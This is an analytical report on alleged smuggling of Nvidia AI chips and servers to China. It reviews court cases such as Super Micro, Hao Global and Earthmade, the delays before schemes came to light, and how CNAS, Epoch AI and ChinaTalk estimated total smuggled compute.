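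The ALX case also shows how little officials can learn from an export declaration alone. Investigators found the 21 shipments in export records, which listed freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the recipients. Those companies had never paid ALX for the goods, and the money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. An official with only the export filings would have seen sales to two countries for which no licence was required.

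The longest gap between the end of an alleged scheme and an arrest was in the case of Earthmade Computer, another Californian company. The FBI and its partners arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The alleged conspiracy took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) and CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. The arrest therefore came at least 21 months after the alleged conspiracy ended.

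A Malaysian government official may have known about one diversion of servers to China at least 21 months before the public did. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100s for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, a co-conspirator emailed the official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. The 21-month figure assumes that the email dates from the period of the conspiracy. It is not known what the official did with the information.

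The same purchase works out at about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a GPU if each server held eight. This is within the range of $30,000 to $50,000 a GPU assumed earlier to convert trade values into chip counts.

### Quantities and outcomes

The sums in the charges cover chips that reached China, chips intercepted on the way, and chips the defendants never managed to buy.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Latest known status |
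|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | Servers worth more than $300 million | Owner charged, October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Orders for 1,250 servers, none delivered | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s stopped | Four people charged, November 2025 |
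| Super Micro associates | Servers worth $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million worth diverted in a few weeks | One guilty plea, October 2026; one defendant pleads not guilty; one is a fugitive |
| Hao Global | Chips worth at least $160 million exported or sought | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others plead not guilty |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 servers smuggled and 56 seized | Nine people charged, August 2026 |

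Courts have recorded guilty pleas in two of the seven cases. The rest of the table consists of allegations, and defendants who have not pleaded guilty are presumed innocent.

Hao Global was a dormant company in Texas until its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, began buying chips through it in October 2024. He agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo says Hsu lied about his identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not suggest that it took part in the smuggling. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China. At the average price in Hsu's orders, that would be around 2,200 chips. The $50 million estimate looks high, because Hsu paid only $53 million in total and American agents intercepted some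 of the goods.

The server orders in the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English fell through, so they would add nothing to China's stock of chips. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian company in October 2023, in the name of a Thai buyer. During a compliance review in January 2024, English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email exchange. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and that nobody from the Thai company was included. In early February, the chip designer could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale collapsed. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

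Two companies spotted the problem within about four months of the order, while the charges came 25 months later. A long delay before prosecution does not always mean chips were flowing in the meantime.

### The Super Micro case

The largest alleged scheme involves people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the manufacturer, but the company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identified the defendants as its associates on the day the charges became public. The defendants are Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Steven Chang, who managed sales from its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant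 and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, and the group prepared false documents so that Super Micro would approve the sales. Workers in the United States assembled many of the servers, which then went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and on to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

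The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the charges. Megaspeed was also buying heavily in those weeks, the last before the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline. Prosecutors do not explain the rush, but the approaching licence requirement is a plausible reason.

At the same $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the amounts convert as follows:

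$510 million ≈ 10,200 to 17,000 GPUs

$2.5 billion ≈ 50,000 to 83,000 GPUs.

The smaller amount is the minimum that prosecutors allege for those few weeks. The larger amount, $2.5 billion, is an upper limit for these purchases, because prosecutors do not specify in the charges how much of it went to China. That limit is about eight times the value of the Earthmade case, the next largest, so any total drawn from court cases depends mostly on how the analyst counts this scheme.

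An analyst watching trade statistics might well have looked at the wrong country. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. If the buyer was in Thailand, its imports would not have appeared in Malaysia's April 2025 surge, even though $510 million equals almost a fifth of that month's record. The customs papers for the shipments from Taiwan could also have been accurate, since the alleged deception was about where the servers would go next.

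On-site inspection should have filled that gap, but the defendants allegedly prepared for it with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. They placed replicas in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, about three months after the busy weeks of April and May. They reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas and their boxes.

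An inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers could be fooled into reporting that every server was present. It would be much harder to fool an inspector who switched on a sample of the machines and read the chips' identification numbers electronically. The value of any physical count of AI chips, including Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, therefore depends on what the inspectors tested.

The number of replicas also suggests the scale of the diversion. If 2,000 replicas each stood in for a missing eight-GPU server, the missing servers would have been worth $480 million to $800 million. Prosecutors say only that there were "thousands" of replicas, so the value could be several times higher, but some replicas may have stood in for servers that were never ordered.

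The charges became public on 19 March 2026, about ten months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, 511 days after mid-May 2025, to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. His sentencing is scheduled for 8 September 2027. The plea establishes only Sun's guilt. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang remains a fugitive. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was postponed to March 2027 because Super Micro had received a subpoena that might matter to the defence.

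The Indian Express also reports that the indictment dates the start of the scheme to about October 2023. The delay is 29 months counted from then, but at most 26 months counted from the 2024 purchases.

### What officials knew before the charges

The date of a charge is when the public could learn about a scheme, but the government may already have been acting on it for months by then. The Hao Global case has the clearest dates.

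| Event | Date | Days after the first export |
|---|---|---|
| The first chips leave for Singapore, on their way to Hong Kong | 25 November 2024 | 0 |
| Commerce agents stop a shipment in Atlanta | 24 February 2025 | 91 |
| Agents seize chips at a New Jersey warehouse | 13 May 2025 | 169 |
| Hsu and his company plead guilty under seal | 10 October 2025 | 319 |
| The court releases the records | 8 December 2025 | 378 |

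American officials therefore acted against the scheme within 91 days of its first export, but the public did not learn of it until day 378. Judging the government's speed by the public date would make it look about four times slower than it was. The true difference could be larger, because the agents in Atlanta may have been suspicious before the shipment arrived.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the case and two related arrests together. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) dates Hsu's arrest to May, so the government kept the arrest quiet for about seven months.

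The Wire China's account suggests why investigators might have wanted secrecy. After losing the Atlanta shipment of 32 boards with up to eight GPUs each, Hsu began sending chips to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's name with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". When federal agents took the chips from New Jersey, Fanyue Gong, who allegedly ran the relabelling, and his associates thought thieves had taken them.

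On 20 May 2025 someone linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered an undercover agent $1 million for the return of the goods, and the agents pretended to cooperate. A team allegedly organised by Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia data-centre company, inspected the chips on 27 May, and an affiliate then wired the money to a government-controlled account. Agents detained the goods again the next day, when the smugglers arrived with three trucks. Announcing the first seizure would probably have ended the operation before Yuan became involved. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

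The trade continued for a time after officials learned of it. The relabelling operation started after the Atlanta seizure, and investigators found five deliveries of chips to the warehouses. They say smugglers shipped relabelled chips to Canada as "adapters", probably to be sent on to China.

In the Janford case, too, law enforcement stopped two planned exports before the arrests. The government therefore detected the activity before it became public, but the announcement doesn't say when the exports were stopped, so it is unclear how much earlier.

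Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges sooner after the first known enforcement action. The coast guard seized 56 servers in May 2026, and prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on 24 August, 85 to 115 days later. The defendants allegedly smuggled 74 other servers to China before the seizure, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) says that all 130 were B300 servers and that the accused include Super Micro employees. Racks with B300-generation chips first reached customers in July 2025, so the exports probably began no more than 13 months before the charges.

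The Keelung case includes the first known prosecution of an Nvidia employee over chip diversion. Prosecutors describe the employee, a manager, as the network's "core figure". Nvidia says it found no sign that he knew of the alleged scheme, and it told Taiwanese officials it disagreed with the charges. Taiwan has not yet aligned its export rules with American ones, so prosecutors relied on other offences, charging the manager with forgery and breach of trust. An analyst who searches only for export-control prosecutions could miss such a case.

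### TSMC-made dies in Huawei's processors

A laboratory exposed what may have been the largest evasion, rather than a criminal investigation. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor that many outsiders had assumed was made in China. Inside, it found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a processor's circuits) made by TSMC.

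Reuters reported the discovery on 22 October and said that TSMC had informed the US government. Within days, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Lennart Heim later estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of the design Sophgo ordered, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei.

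The Commerce Department responded quickly once the physical evidence existed. It ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024, 20 days after the Reuters report. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the due-diligence rule for chip factories.

The earlier delay is harder to measure because the production and delivery dates are in TSMC's and Sophgo's files. The upper limit is a little over four years, from the cut-off in September 2020 to the discovery. The delay was presumably much shorter for most of the dies.

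Trade data had little chance of revealing the orders. Bare dies fall under the same broad customs codes as ordinary processors, which Taiwan sends to China in enormous quantities every month. The direct customer was a Chinese company that could lawfully buy many of TSMC's products. The exporter and importer could both have declared the goods, value and recipient accurately, in which case mirror statistics would have matched. Customs forms do not record who will use a chip design, which was the missing fact.

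The discovery also lowered estimates of how many chips Chinese factories could make without TSMC, because analysts had to move some chips from domestic production to imports. Estimates of China's total stock that already included the finished Ascend processors did not need to rise, except to add any dies that Huawei had stored but not yet built into processors.

### Schemes that have not surfaced yet

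The 31-month median probably understates how long such schemes take to surface, because recent schemes with long delays are still missing from the sample (right truncation).

Suppose four smuggling schemes start every January from 2023 to 2026. In each group, one surfaces after 12 months, one after 24, one after 36 and one after 48, so the true average delay is 30 months. At the end of 2026, an analyst collects all the schemes that have surfaced.

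| Schemes starting in | Delays visible by the end of 2026 | Average visible delay | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 12, 24 and 36 months | 24 months | 1 |
| January 2024 | 12 and 24 months | 18 months | 2 |
| January 2025 | 12 months | 12 months | 3 |
| January 2026 | None | None | 4 |

The analyst finds six of the sixteen schemes, with an average delay of

(12 + 24 + 36 + 12 + 24 + 12) ÷ 6 = 20 months,

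which is a third less than the true average. The visible delay also falls from 24 months to 12 between the first group and the third, so investigators seem to have become twice as fast when nothing has changed.

The real cases have the same pattern. The five American schemes that allegedly began in 2022 or 2023 took 26 months or more to produce charges, while Hao Global, which began in October 2024, took 14 months. Enforcement may have improved, and the Atlanta seizure after 91 days is some evidence of that. But a scheme that began in October 2024 and took as long to surface as ALX would not become public until August 2027. No case in the table could have a delay much longer than four years, because the chip controls date only from October 2022.

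Some of the missing cases are already under investigation. The Megaspeed inquiry, for example, had produced no charges by late November 2026. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reported in December that prosecutors were seeking records from Nvidia for that inquiry and another into the diversion of Super Micro products. Such investigations can end without charges, so an analyst cannot simply add them to the table as cases whose delay is still growing.

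Comparing schemes at the same length of time after they started would remove much of the bias. In the invented example, a quarter of the schemes in every group old enough to judge surface within a year, so the false improvement disappears. This calculation requires the number of schemes that started each year, including those nobody has found. For real smuggling, outsiders know only about the cases that surfaced, and waiting longer will not add the schemes that never surface.

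## Estimates of the total smuggled

Court cases and press reports cover only the smuggling that someone discovered, so any estimate of the total includes a guess at the rest. CNAS made the first detailed estimate, for 2024. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, have since estimated the total up to the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Published | Period | Median | 90 percent interval |
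|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 11 June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 780,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | March or April 2026 | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | 29 April 2026 | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

The medians for the longer period are fairly close, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three estimates draw on many of the same press reports, and ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024.

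### Vendors multiplied by sales

CNAS based most of its estimate on the number of vendors in China selling restricted chips and how many each one sold. The Wall Street Journal had reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips, and its reporters had been in direct contact with 25 of them. CNAS assumed that the true number could be half or double that, and set a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150 vendors. It used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month for each vendor's sales.

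It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times and collects the results. A hand calculation comes close to the middle of those results. Because the ranges are lopsided, it uses the geometric mean of each (the square root of the two ends multiplied together):

√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 vendors

√(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130 chips a month, or about 1,560 a year

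75 × 1,560 = 117,000 chips.

The sales range affects this result much more than the vendor count does. News reports implied that the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, which would give 15,000 chips for 75 vendors. CNAS made that average the bottom of its range because reporters had also heard of single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because bigger operations might have gone unnoticed. That is reasonable, but most of the 140,000 chips therefore come from an assumption about large sellers.

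CNAS also allowed for smuggling through genuine cloud companies. It assumed that between one and ten of them might take part, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent. These ranges imply anywhere from 4,000 to 990,000 smuggled chips a year, which helps explain the very wide interval. CNAS gave a 75 percent chance that only the small vendors mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. The 20 percent now looks low, because the two largest entries in Epoch AI's later table of cases both involve a company in Southeast Asia that bought servers in bulk.

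CNAS's 132 marketplace listings allow a rough check. Of these, 57 were for servers and 75 for single cards, and where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 GPUs.

This is the stock on one date in December 2024, not a year's sales. Some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have been offering the same goods. CNAS calls the data patchy and treats it mainly as evidence that a market exists.

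### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI instead started by collecting allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips had left legitimate supply chains. It left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro associates | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia and Li Ming | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Five brokers and resellers from press reports | 9,300 | 9,200 |
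| Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor | 3,800 | 3,500 |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

(The rows are rounded and do not add up exactly. The values given for Aperia and Li Ming, $250 million and $140 million, match the $390 million in the Singapore fraud case.)

The total in H100e is higher than the number of chips because many of the chips are Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes half of the Super Micro chips were B200s, each with about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so 80,000 chips count as roughly 140,000 H100e.

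The Super Micro case and Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs make up 89 percent of the table's total, but nobody has established how many of the chips in either case reached China.

If these cases are a quarter of all diversion, the simplest calculation gives

282,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1,128,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's median for this side of its model is only about 530,000, because it discounts the cases before allowing for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China in the Super Micro case, and between zero and all 50,000 of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case. It then multiplies everything by a factor for the accuracy of the reporting, which has a median of 80 percent. The table below applies these discounts in turn, using the middle of each range.

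| Step | Cases, in H100e | Divided by 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All allegations at face value | 282,000 | 1,128,000 |
| Three-quarters of the Super Micro servers | 247,000 | 987,000 |
| Half of the missing Megaspeed chips | 191,000 | 765,000 |
| 80 percent reporting accuracy | 153,000 | 612,000 |
| Epoch AI's median | about 133,000 | about 530,000 |

The published discounts therefore explain most of the drop but leave about 80,000 H100e unexplained. Epoch AI's medians may differ from the middle of its ranges. For example, if its median for Megaspeed were about 13,500 diverted chips instead of 25,000, the hand calculation would reach 530,000. Smaller discounts on the other cases could have the same effect.

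The detection rate matters more than any of these discounts. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The note probably gives the interval used in the model. Such models often use a lognormal (a lopsided distribution), whose median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. That is 24.5 percent for 10 and 60, and 28 percent for 10 and 80. Dividing the 153,000 H100e of discounted cases by a rate of 60 percent gives a total of 255,000, and dividing by 10 percent gives 1.53 million. Epoch AI's interval for the diversion side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of its width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

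### A detection rate from other crimes

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI says it based its assumed rate partly on evidence from tax evasion, where it puts detection at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 33 percent. It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves financial fraud.

The comparison has some merit. Like tax evaders and fraudulent companies, chip smugglers leave invoices, bank transfers and company registrations, so one discovery can expose earlier deals. Unlike drugs, which get used up, a server can also turn up years later with its serial number intact.

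But the institutions that detect these crimes are very different. A tax authority knows who its taxpayers are and can audit a random sample of them to estimate roughly how much evasion it normally misses, whereas no agency can inspect a random sample of all the Nvidia servers sold abroad. CNAS counted six American export-control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and says that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly restrict investigations inside China. For these reasons, the true detection rate could be well below 25 percent.

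However, more of the trade will count as detected under Epoch AI's definition than under one that required an official finding, because Epoch AI includes newspaper reports and chips that are unaccounted for, as well as offences that an authority has established.

A single rate also ignores the size of the scheme. An operation that buys $2.5 billion of servers has to deal with a manufacturer, auditors, banks and inspectors, and any of them may raise the alarm, whereas a broker with 50 chips may never attract attention. Suppose investigators and reporters find 80 percent of the volume in very large schemes but only 25 percent in the rest. After the same discounts, Super Micro and Megaspeed amount to 129,000 H100e and the smaller cases to 24,000:

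129,000 ÷ 0.8 + 24,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 257,000 H100e.

That total is less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion. If the rate for the smaller cases is 5 percent, though, the total rises to about 641,000. The table has too few cases to show which total is closer to the truth.

Right truncation also affects the detection rate. Epoch AI published its estimate only 119 days after the end of 2025, when many of that year's schemes had yet to surface, so the detection rate for 2025 should have been lower than for 2024. The arrest in the Earthmade Computer case, five months after publication, added an alleged $300 million of servers shipped in 2023 and 2024. At about $35,000 a GPU, that is some 8,600 chips, or 3 percent of the original case total. One case of this size hardly changes the estimate, but another as large as the Super Micro case would.

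### What reporters learned from sellers

Journalists have learned of smuggling much sooner than courts have, mainly by talking to dealers in China. In 2023 they found deals for tens of chips at a time. Gregory Allen, an export controls analyst, wrote in testimony to a House committee that industry sources told him large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024. By August of that year, three American news organisations had described it in detail.

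The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which, according to Allen, provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. In one case, a Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. According to CNAS's summary, the broker helped the company set up a shell company with its own website and rented space in a data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

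The largest figure came from the Financial Times, which reported on 24 July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in April. The newspaper cited sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals (Singh, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*). Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui were selling B200s, H100s and H200s. Epoch AI says the report attributed nearly $400 million of the sales to one reseller, Gate of the Era.

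The article appeared 84 days after the start of May, when several distributors began selling B200s. Taiwan's trade statistics had shown a surge of equipment to Malaysia before the article, but no official record had identified chips reaching China. The charges in the Super Micro case, which cover servers sent to China that spring, became public 238 days after the article.

The $1 billion figure is an estimate, however. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) attributes it to contracts the newspaper reviewed. A contract shows that two companies agreed on a sale, but the seller may never have delivered. If a distributor sells a server to a second distributor, which then sells it to a data-centre supplier, adding up the contracts counts the same machine twice. Dealers may also exaggerate their business to attract customers, and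 the ones who talk to reporters may not be typical. Reuters could not verify the report.

The contracts also cannot show how the chips got to China. Super Micro servers appeared repeatedly in the Financial Times article, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of them were part of the scheme that prosecutors later described. Adding the newspaper's total to the prosecutors' total could therefore count thousands of servers twice.

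### A second estimate from the resale market

Epoch AI does not add the resale-based and diversion-based estimates together, because it treats them as separate measures of the same trade. Almost every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold to a buyer in China, so the two estimates should roughly match.

Epoch AI's resale model is based on CNAS's method. Epoch AI keeps the interval of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumes that each vendor sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which is CNAS's monthly range of 17 to 1,000 multiplied by twelve. For April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking H20 sales, it raises the upper limit to a rate of 40,000 a year to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era. It then assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers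 whom reporters could find, and scales the result up to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI converts the Financial Times figure into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would be 176,000 H100e, a little over a third of Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 for 2025. For that median to be right, the newspaper must have seen only part of the market even during the H20 ban, or sales must have been higher in other months.

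To combine the two sides, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a total from each and averages them, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, close to the higher of the two medians despite that weighting. This happens because both distributions have a few very high values. Suppose that each side is equally likely to give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million, so that both have a median of 600,000. The nine possible averages, with equal weights, are

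300,000; 450,000; 450,000; 600,000; 1,050,000; 1,050,000; 1,200,000; 1,200,000; 1,800,000.

Their median is 1,050,000, because one high draw can pull an average up. The real effect is much smaller, but part of the 660,000 comes from how Epoch AI combined its results, not from additional evidence of smuggling.

Averaging also narrows the interval, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent. They are probably correlated to some extent, because five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables and both sides rely on press reports, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

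### ChinaTalk's figure and the changing estimate for 2024

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches its total by simple addition. It takes CNAS's median of 140,000 chips for 2024, counts each as one H100 and adds the result of its own simulation for 2025:

140,000 + 312,000 = 452,000 H100e.

The article giving this estimate must have appeared between 19 March 2026, when the Super Micro case it discusses became public, and 29 April 2026, when Epoch AI cited the estimate. Epoch AI's page dates the estimate to April 2025, but the article covers the whole of that year, so "2025" is probably a mistake for "2026".

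The Super Micro charges also had a large effect on the result. After the news, ChinaTalk raised the lower limit for smuggling, which increased the simulation's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The increase reflected new information about smuggling rather than additional shipments.

Estimates for 2024 have risen too. In October 2023, the CNAS report forecast a 50 percent chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. A later Epoch AI article on Chinese computing power suggested "tens of thousands". The table gives later medians as Epoch AI lists them, so the CNAS median is slightly below 140,000.

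| Year | Estimate | Median number of chips | Median H100e | Days from the year's end to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 162 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 484 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 78 to 119 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 119 |

The estimate for 2024 rose by 24 percent in chips and 54 percent in H100e over the 322 days between the two reports. About half of the increase in H100e comes from the larger number of chips, and the rest from the assumed mix. CNAS assumed that about 67 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, and Epoch AI about 83 percent, with the remainder being slower A100s. The interval narrowed from 17,000–772,000 chips to 66,000–440,000 as cases from that year became known.

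Even the later estimate gives little indication of when in 2024 the chips arrived. Epoch AI divided its annual figure among the quarters according to Nvidia's H100 production, with a delay of one quarter. The steady rise in the quarterly figures therefore comes from the production data. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its public database of chip ownership on 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Until then, the database's total for China excluded them.

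### Objections and outside checks

Nvidia disputes that smuggling is a serious problem. It has claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. After the Financial Times report, it told Reuters that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or financial sense, because it services only authorised products. The first claim can no longer be defended after the guilty pleas in the Hao Global and Super Micro cases. Lawfare describes how Steve Burke of the hardware channel Gamers Nexus traced a smuggling chain on film and found people in mainland China willing to discuss it on the record. But the pleas and the film are far from enough to support a total of several hundred thousand chips.

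ChinaTalk's stronger objection is about servicing. It doubts how much of the smuggled hardware works in large clusters without Nvidia's help. An estimate in H100e counts a broken or badly connected chip at full speed, so it could overstate China's usable computing power even if the chip count were correct.

Prices suggest that buyers were not deterred. CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. Epoch AI reports higher prices, in some cases one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The difference affects estimates of chip numbers based on sales value, because $1 billion buys half as many chips at double the price.

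Nvidia's revised accounts weaken one of CNAS's supporting arguments. CNAS contrasted Singapore's large share of Nvidia's revenue with the only 300 AI companies founded in all of Southeast Asia since 2013, and inferred that a reasonable share of the chips was going to China. The revised accounts show that most of the revenue billed to Singapore came from companies based elsewhere. CNAS's simulation did not use the Singapore figure, so its median is unaffected.

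CNAS also acknowledges that its approach focuses on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably understates the difficulties. Its estimate could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low if reporters have missed some operations.

ChinaTalk tried to check China's total computing power by estimating demand. Its supply count, which includes about a million H100e rented abroad, came to 2.8 million. The next day ChinaTalk published a companion article under the same title, which estimated that China needed at least 558,000 H100e for its known AI workloads. Assuming that only 20 percent of all its chips are working at any moment, the article arrived at

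558,000 ÷ 0.2 = 2.79 million H100e.

The agreement is striking but can't confirm the smuggling estimate. If 24 percent of the chips were working, the total would fall by 465,000, to about 2.33 million. That drop is larger than ChinaTalk's entire count of smuggled chips, and the article gives 10 to 30 percent as the plausible range for that share.

Trade statistics are a more useful check because they do not depend on dealers' stories or an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of 17 September 2026, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to misdescribe servers leaving Malaysia but less reason to do so in China, where reselling them is legal. At $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would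 be 64,000 to 107,000 chips, or 14 to 23 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

Some of the gap may come from Malaysian-made servers sold through Hong Kong, since China records imports by country of origin, and some may come from ordinary servers. Even if these explained the whole gap, that would not rule out Epoch AI's total, because the figures cover only one route and only servers that Chinese importers declared as servers.

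## What the delay means for watching a stockpile grow

An analyst misses a larger share of a stockpile when the delay is longer or the stockpile is growing faster. By Epoch AI's median estimates, China's stock of smuggled AI chips more than quadrupled during 2025, so an analyst with year-old information would have known of less than a quarter of it by December.

### The share a delay hides

Suppose a stock of chips doubles every T months and an analyst learns of every chip exactly L months after it arrives. The analyst's figure for today is then the stock of L months ago. As a share of today's stock, the visible part is 2^(−L/T), and the unseen part is

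1 − 2^(−L/T).

For a stock that doubles every year (T = 12), delays of one month, one year and two years give

1 − 2^(−1/12) ≈ 6 percent

1 − 2^(−12/12) = 50 percent

1 − 2^(−24/12) = 75 percent.

If a stockpile grows at a constant rate, an analyst whose data is a year old misses the same share of it each year, but a growing number of chips. If the stock doubles each year, from 100,000 to 200,000 to 400,000 chips, the analyst always misses half, which is 100,000 chips in the second year and 200,000 in the third.

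AI computing power has recently grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data and reports, gave growth in computing capacity as 2.6-fold in a year in November 2026. The doubling time is then

T = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 8.7 months.

The table also includes a tripling because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100e, tripled in 2025.

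| Delay | Unseen if the stock doubles in a year | Unseen at 2.6-fold growth | Unseen if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| 4 months | 21% | 27% | 31% |
| 12 months | 50% | 62% | 67% |
| 24 months | 75% | 85% | 89% |
| 31 months | 83% | 92% | 94% |

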